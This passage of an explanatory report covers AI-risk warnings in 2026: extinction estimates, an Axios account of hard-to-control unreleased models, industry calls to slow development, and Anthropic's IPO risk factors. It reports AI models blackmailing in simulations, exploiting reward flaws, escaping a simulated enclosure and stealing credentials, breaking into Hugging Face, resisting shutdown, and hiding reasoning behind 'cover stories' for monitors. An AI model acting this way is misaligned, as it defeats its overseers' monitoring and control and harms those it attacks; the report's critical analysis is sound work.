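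Some reports changed the estimate slightly. Paddo, for example, gives it as more than 10% "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the estimate was Hubinger's own view, not an official Anthropic figure.

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly he believes something will happen. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Personal probabilities are usually defined precisely through betting. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Since nobody would be alive to collect on Hubinger's event, the bet in this case is only a thought experiment.

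People can test a forecaster who makes many such estimates by checking whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happen. This doesn't work for a single estimate of extinction, and the passing of time will hardly help. Suppose Hubinger says 10% and a sceptic says 0.1%. Hubinger then gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and the sceptic gives it 99.9%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start and was still alive in 2036 should trust the sceptic only slightly more, by about 53 to 47.

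Ha objected that the figure had no calculation behind it that others could check, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) (Chinese for "AI companies keep warning of doomsday: real worry or another way of showing off?"). He is right that Hubinger's post contained none. A calculation might multiply three estimates:

- the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years;
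- the chance that it does not act as people intend, if somebody builds it;
- the chance that it then kills everyone.

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 40% and 50% gives 10%, while three values of 20% give 0.8%. Publishing the parts would let critics say which one they rejected and why, though it would not make the parts objective. "More than 10%" is also vague, since it covers both 11% and 90%.

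Hubinger's figure is good evidence of how worried a well-informed person is, but much weaker evidence of the actual risk. Although he gave no calculation, he has spent years studying how models misbehave, and his estimate may draw on that experience, as a doctor's guess about a patient's chances may draw on cases she could not list. But the doctor has seen what happened to similar patients, and no researcher has yet observed a superintelligence.

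Outsiders can examine some of the research behind his worry. In simulations published by Anthropic, some models resorted to blackmail. In another experiment, published in August, a model that had learned in training to exploit flaws in its reward system broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials. According to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, the British AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. These results show that developers cannot yet make their models behave reliably, but not how likely it is that a much more capable model would kill anyone.

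Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did. But he told the public, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, that the company had no plan for its central problem. An employee who cared only about the share price would have had reason not to say so. This admission is more useful than his percentage because Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan, which other researchers could then evaluate.

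### Two dozen sources on unreleased models

On 24 November Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), an account of the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI that cites more than two dozen sources familiar with it. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

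The sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. A more capable model gets better at earning them by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that developers check for bad intentions by reading the reasoning many models write before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

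In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had disclosed six days earlier that it had paused training some systems, and that it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra while developers brought it up to the company's safety standards. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

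Anthropic's last point matters because one proposal was to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. An unreleased research model had carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so a model can do damage before any customer has used it. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had also warned, when he signed the July statement, that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced abilities into private systems, where few people could examine them.

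All the politicians quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* were Democrats. Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked his party to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority and said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology they cannot control. According to Mills, many of the employees thought so too.

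The Axios report does not show how serious the problem is. Its sources are anonymous, so nobody outside Axios can judge their seniority, their motives or whether several were repeating the same story. Two dozen people would also be a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who, according to LinkedIn, worked at the two companies in July, and some of the sources worked at neither. "Many employees" is therefore the sources' impression rather than a count. The report also contains no measurements, such as the number of tests in which a model escaped control or how often one disguised its reasoning.

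The claim that the models are powerful is easier to check. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, that an Anthropic mathematician presented with help from an unreleased version of Claude. Other mathematicians can examine a proof line by line, but outsiders cannot examine a failed safety test that the company keeps private. Casar's suggestion would help with this if Congress asked the witnesses for test records as well as opinions.

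### Shares, selection and silence

Serazio's argument that danger attracts investors applies to employees too, because many of them hold shares. Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch made a similar point about the latest warnings, but her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked more like companies failing to understand their models than polished publicity.

In premarket trading on the morning the Axios report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time. IBTimes UK does not claim that the report caused the fall, and one morning's prices are weak evidence. It is more telling that some of the sources wanted to stop training new models. A company that did this would give up much of the growth its investors are paying for, so employees who ask for it are arguing against their own financial interest.

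Selection is a more serious problem than shares. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to apply for jobs at these companies, and those who worry about it are especially likely to choose Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and promoted the new company as the more careful one. The July signatures fit this pattern. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company with its LinkedIn headcount, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

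| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees, although both companies train frontier models. This may be partly because Anthropic's chief executive signed, which made it easy for his staff to do the same.

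Selection can explain why a company has many worried employees, but it does not easily explain why they become more worried. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the laboratories began to shift in June, as internal tests showed more capable and persistent models. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". If accounts like these are typical, staff were reacting to something they had seen. But these accounts come from a few people, and close colleagues can also alarm one another.

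About 96% of the employees in Trask's figures did not sign. Some presumably disagreed with the statement, while others may have been afraid to sign, had no opinion because they worked in areas such as sales, or never heard of it. People who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to organise a letter saying so, and someone who resigns because the work seems harmless will get less attention than someone who resigns with a warning. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff at each company would give a better idea of how common the fear is, because it would also reach people who don't sign letters.

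## Company leaders ask for slower development, June to November 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, going further than "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement he had signed. Because he runs Anthropic, one of the two leading developers, people could compare his request with what the company did before and after it.

### Why self-improvement became the main warning

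Recursive self-improvement, the cycle that Irving John Good described in 1965, would shorten the time between new models. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Three generations then take 21 months (12 + 6 + 3) instead of 36, and safety researchers have less and less time to examine each model before the next one arrives. Real gains would probably be smaller, because experiments need time and computing power even when AI writes the code.

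Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

Anthropic and OpenAI both centred their June warnings on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic called largely automated self-improvement plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it by March 2028, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. OpenAI presented it as a goal because an automated researcher could speed up science. Anthropic put more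 emphasis on the risk of losing control.

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that the industry might slow down together. Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI proposed an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", a version of an idea it had promoted since 2023. Daily Sabah notes that both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks at the time and had just filed preliminary papers for stock market listings.

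Sam Altman sounded more worried after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, Axios reported.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The Hugging Face attack had also alarmed him. He argued that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

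METR later provided some independent support for the claim about speed. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's own help explained much of the increase (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it does not establish how fast the whole field is moving.

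Amodei's botnet forecast has a date, between March and September 2027, unlike OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter. He predicted only that agents would be capable of such an attack, so the absence of one in 2027 would not refute him. Checking the forecast would require testing whether agents can take over a large simulated network.

Amodei's conclusion also depends on researchers making good use of the extra time. He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling models that could. He compared it to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures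 Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can examine training as well as finished models and report incidents.
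- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Of the proposed steps, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers this promise credible because it costs money and limits what managers can do or keep secret, whereas the other steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* puts the payments to one evaluator, Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. Payments that large make the promise costly, but they add to the doubts about Accenture's independence. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, although bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the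 bank.

Evaluators matter to Amodei's plan because rivals are more likely to believe a later promise to slow down if outsiders can check it. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, since a company could welcome them and continue training at full speed.

The third step is the hardest. Amodei thought American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories were free to continue, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, which might widen the American lead over three to five years and leave more room to negotiate. The American and Chinese governments could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later set a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement.

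The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure how fast AI is being developed. The cold war arms treaties that Amodei took as a model limited missiles, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground ones, which they could not. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering questions. Inspectors inside could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

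### A common limit, and how to measure it

On 28 September Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI published a paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. His co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the field's best-known outside critics, as well as Jack Clark, a senior figure at Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at its rival OpenAI.

Chan told reporters the next day that people can't completely trust the companies "to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He said that companies often ran new models internally without the usual safeguards, and that the AI tools investigators had used to review the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable". Unreliable tools are a problem for any plan to slow down until monitoring improves, because developers depend on them to read far more material than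 people could.

Pachocki had already written in early September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree on common limits to their models' capability and not cross them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a defined milestone. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* adds that he expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring could improve.

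He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better) and which OpenAI had also reported for GPT-2. Unlike most tests, it doesn't become useless once models score close to 100%. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), an article on a business website, reports OpenAI's own figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity in the usual sense cannot fall below 1, the score of a model that predicts every word with certainty, so these figures must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

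Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not directly measure the tasks people care about, and that a model can become more capable through better reasoning while its score stays the same. The computing threshold that the Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 had a similar weakness. To compare scores, rivals would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

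Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that the proposal did not include a first limit or a date. Until someone sets them, a company can support the proposal without changing its plans.

### Who agreed and who refused

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

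None of the three said how much slower development should be, so the New Indian Express column concludes that the endorsements "cost nothing". This is slightly unfair to Altman, whose promise about evaluators was specific enough for others to check, but fairer to Musk. The column says that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company SpaceXAI had called President Trump to oppose a plan for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

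Trump rejected a slowdown. He called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, the Associated Press reported, and said "whoever wins AI wins". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers train their models on, also opposed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the industry needed a general slowdown.

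Chinese state media also criticized Amodei's essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and protect American dominance. Amodei probably expected such criticism, since the essay asked for tighter chip controls as well as China's cooperation.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful because they are liable for damage their models cause. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon a product that misbehaved. The customer argument fails in the Hugging Face case because the victim was not using OpenAI's agents. Sacks's argument is stronger because a victim can sue. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei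 wants to keep liability and add regulation.

Gary Marcus said in June that the companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meaning marketing before a public sale of shares. Their listing plans did give them a motive, but Anthropic continued to call for a slowdown after completing a record $81 billion offering in November. On the 30th, less than two weeks after trading began, Amodei published a second essay with more detailed demands and announced a delay in training. This suggests that marketing before the sale was not the whole explanation, although the company still had reasons to please investors, because its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. They rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is not enough to establish why.

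Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, thought the companies were focusing on the wrong danger. She saw the real one as already "in the present", in lost jobs, wider surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September that armies were already using AI systems to kill people. Slowing the development of frontier models would do little about either complaint, since employers, police forces and armies can do all this with the models they already have. Embedded evaluators might help a little if their duties covered how customers use the models, but Amodei's plan is mainly about how companies build them.

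### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and have a board committee oversee safety. Altman said the accord included a promise to develop shared standards and best practices.

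Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not legally oblige any signatory to slow its training, delay a release or obey an auditor who finds a problem. In CSET's terms, the companies tied their hands only loosely, because the only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment. The accord may still be useful as a public standard by which journalists and employees can judge the companies.

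### What the companies did

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so a company can keep training models without contradicting his essay. The useful test is whether the company develops them as slowly as it recommends.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate |
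| August | OpenAI | Said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Said it had suspended its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
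| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to build others |

OpenAI lost time through its pauses and probably lost sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns about the model, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI takes its safety problems seriously, but weaker evidence that it wants slower development in general, because it was responding to particular failures.

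Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The company must have done most of the work on it earlier, and Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models. Still, a reader who took his call for slower progress literally could reasonably have expected some change in the timetable, and none was visible from outside the company.

The change Anthropic made in February, seven months before it asked everyone to slow down, is harder to reconcile with the essay. The company had promised to stop developing models that it could not make safe. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

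By the end of November Anthropic had postponed training a new model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest example of a company slowing down as a precaution. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that it had suspended the public release of new frontier models. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence.

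The six-week delay, the headline measure, may achieve less than its length suggests, because smaller experiments continued in the meantime. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The group expects that the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

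### Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic and OpenAI answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that a company that slows down alone only lets others overtake it. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In the dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Promises to slow down do not help unless somebody punishes cheating, because each side would otherwise gain by breaking them.

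The companies' statements describe a slightly easier problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI would each prefer to slow down as long as the other did, each needs only to be confident that the other is keeping its word. A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute calls this situation "Trust", according to The New Indian Express. Evaluators who can confirm that a rival has slowed down might be enough to solve it. The preprint uses "Subversion" for the situation Amodei fears with China, in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to catch up.

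The reply explains well why neither company has stopped altogether. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead while its rivals trained much the same models.

Competition law gives the companies another partial excuse. Sacks says the two leaders need nobody's permission to slow down, which is true if each acts separately. If they agreed on a pace, regulators might treat them as a cartel, which is what Il Foglio calls the proposal. OpenAI representatives have said they discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, but Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and for that reason does not want the company winning it to set the pace.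 Amodei now says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

The excuse is much weaker for smaller steps. A six-week delay uses up roughly 12% to 23% of the lead over China that Amodei describes, and Anthropic decided it could accept this without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which implies that a leader could relieve some of the pressure by slowing down. He thinks leading is worthwhile because it gives Anthropic more power to pull other companies towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that leading also encourages those companies to race, and that by Amodei's own account Anthropic could exert some of this influence from second place.

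Anthropic's waiting period is the hardest part to excuse. Amodei recommends that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and he says the company may lengthen it.

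## Anthropic's warning to investors, October 2026

On 26 October 2026, five weeks before Amodei announced the delay in training, Anthropic published the document it needed to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Unlike an essay or an open letter, the warning exposed Anthropic to lawsuits from people who bought the shares if it was false or left out something important.

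### What the law asks for

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, on a form called an S-1. Most of the form is a prospectus describing the business, its finances and the terms of the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and by late September reporters had seen a version circulating among investors.

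SEC rules require a section on "risk factors", the main things that make the investment risky. A company knows far more about itself than investors do, and without the rule it could withhold bad news. In Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management described the requirement as part of what a company must do to list on an American exchange.

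Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that managed the sale can also be liable, unless they show that they took reasonable care. Buyers can recover losses only up to the offer price, and they cannot recover losses that the defendants show had other causes.

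Under these rules, understating a danger carries much more legal risk than exaggerating it. An investor who loses money because Anthropic concealed a danger has a claim, whereas one who read about a danger that never materialised has usually lost nothing. A careful lawyer will therefore list almost every danger anybody has raised, including the unlikely ones.

The law also affects the tense companies use to describe risks. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. That may be why Anthropic's first risk factor, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, begins by stating that the company's models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended and misaligned ways.

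### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic worded its gravest warning as a report of people's concerns. It wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The passage, quoted at length in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), lists misuse, replication, use as a weapon and a high degree of autonomy as the conditions that would make the danger greatest.

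Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because their goals differ from people's or they try to preserve themselves. They might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Reporters disagree about whether the blackmail warning covers present models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents it as a concern about future systems only. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic admitted existing models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Her account fits better with the blackmail simulations Anthropic has published. The company also disclosed the four break-ins by its models and said it had found no evidence that the models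 pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic was more direct about weapons. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It called its safeguards against this "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around some of them.

The filing describes recursive self-improvement as a hazard inside the company. Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that a misaligned model could "undermine that work" or introduce faults into the training of later models. Anthropic told investors that such faults would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It added that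 its ability to measure models' alignment might decline because they were getting better at concealing their objectives.

If any of this led to a catastrophe, Anthropic might have to pay for much of the damage itself. It warned that the cost might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover.

### Ninety-three pages

Much of the news coverage focused on the length of the risk section. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* gives the page counts for SpaceX and for Anthropic's draft, and the Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News gives those for the published filing.

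| Filing | Pages | Pages on risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 2026 | 277 | 38 | 14% |
| Anthropic, September draft | 261 | 80 | 31% |
| Anthropic, 26 October | 335 | 93 | 28% |

Mint puts the whole Anthropic document at nearly 440 pages, presumably because it includes the accounts, which lowers the share to 21%. Axios counted words instead and found 69,800 in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 50,400 in Quantinuum's and 15,600 in Meta's.

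Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to human survival, but its risk section is more than three times as long as Meta's. Meta's dates from 2012, when the company went public as Facebook, so part of the difference may reflect a change in legal practice. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

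Many of Anthropic's 88 risk factors also have little to do with catastrophe. They include a dispute with the Pentagon, local opposition to data centres, dependence on a few large customers, and the possibility that the law will one day treat Claude as sentient. A long risk section shows that a company could lose money in many ways and has cautious lawyers, but it gives little indication of how likely the company thinks the worst outcome is.

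SpaceX is more useful for comparing the content of the warning than its length. It owns xAI, so it also sells frontier models and has the same legal duties, but Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If she is right, the law alone cannot explain the warning, and Anthropic's own public statements probably do. Amodei and Evan Hubinger had both given numerical estimates of the chance of human extinction, so leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have given unhappy shareholders an argument against the company. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question in September of how the lawyers would phrase the warning.

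### A warning under oath, or a sales pitch?

The State of AI, a little-known website, argued before the filing that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". It said that officers and directors would now have to sign what the company said about the risk, and large banks would have to vouch for the document. By this argument, the warning is more credible than an essay or an interview because a false statement in it could be expensive.

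Legal liability makes the factual parts of the filing more credible, because Anthropic would be taking a serious legal risk if it misreported the four intrusions or claimed that nobody had got past its safeguards. Liability adds very little credibility to the sentence about extinction. Anthropic wrote that people had raised concerns, which was plainly true, so a court could hardly find the sentence false.

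Others see the danger as part of Anthropic's sales pitch. The Associated Press wrote that the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's "main selling point". The founders themselves linked risk and potential in their letter to shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* quotes the company's belief that the market will reward firms for building trustworthy systems. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called Anthropic's June post on recursive self-improvement potentially scary but "also great marketing".

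Anthropic told investors that Claude had written 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The figures are good publicity for the company's productivity, but they are also evidence of the dependence on its own models that it lists as a danger.

Legal liability limits this kind of advertising. If danger helps sell shares because it implies power, exaggerating the danger also exaggerates what the product can do, and buyers who lost money could sue over it. Some of the admissions would also make poor advertisements. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question for investors is whether misbehaving models will stop the company from growing.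 David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking people to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

### Did Anthropic tell investors less than it tells everyone else?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", presents most alignment problems as routine, and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety.

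Readers can check his complaint against Amodei's public statements. Nolan reports Amodei's estimate of the risk to humanity, and Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info* presents the September draft alongside Amodei's essay from the same month.

| Subject | Anthropic in the filing | Amodei in public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "Concerns have been raised" | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
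| Rogue agents | Could do harm "at scale without human intervention" | Might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| Speed of progress | Models may "advance more rapidly than our ability" to make them safe | AI could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control it |
| Competition | Success depends largely on having the best frontier models | The whole industry should slow down |

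Mowshowitz is right about extinction. The filing does not mention that the chief executive puts the chance of it at one in ten or higher. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* quotes Hubinger as having written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The filing instead presents this as a concern that unnamed people have raised. It also repeats the warning about rogue agents but omits the date and the estimate of the damage.

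The complaint is weaker on the other subjects. Amodei's view of the speed of progress is nearly the same as the filing's, and the first risk factor includes a plain admission of past misbehaviour. Anthropic was also hedging before the lawyers were involved. In June, *When AI builds itself* had said that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control". The contrast is partly between a company and the individuals who work there. A shareholder would also struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden estimates that Amodei and Hubinger had given in public.

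Later events support Mowshowitz's point about the cost of safety. He took the filing to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training, which suggests that it was willing to give up somewhat more than it had told investors. The September draft had not helped investors judge this, because it called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying how much Anthropic spent on it. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July.

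### How the shares sold

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83. On 19 November it became the first frontier AI developer to list on a stock exchange. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company and its founders sold $81.3 billion of shares, and the total reached $93.5 billion after the banks used an option to buy more.

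The price then fell quickly. It closed at $88.91 on the second day, when the Nasdaq Composite lost about 5%, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Fell About 20% From Its First Trade* (2026). On 24 November it dropped another 6.6%, to below the offer price, in what finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026) describes as a sell-off across AI companies. By 30 November it was back at $106.45.

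Investors who explained the fall mostly blamed the market. In *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth said he did not think investors saw anything wrong with the company and that they were "just sceptical of this market". Large offerings are volatile anyway. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 of the biggest, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

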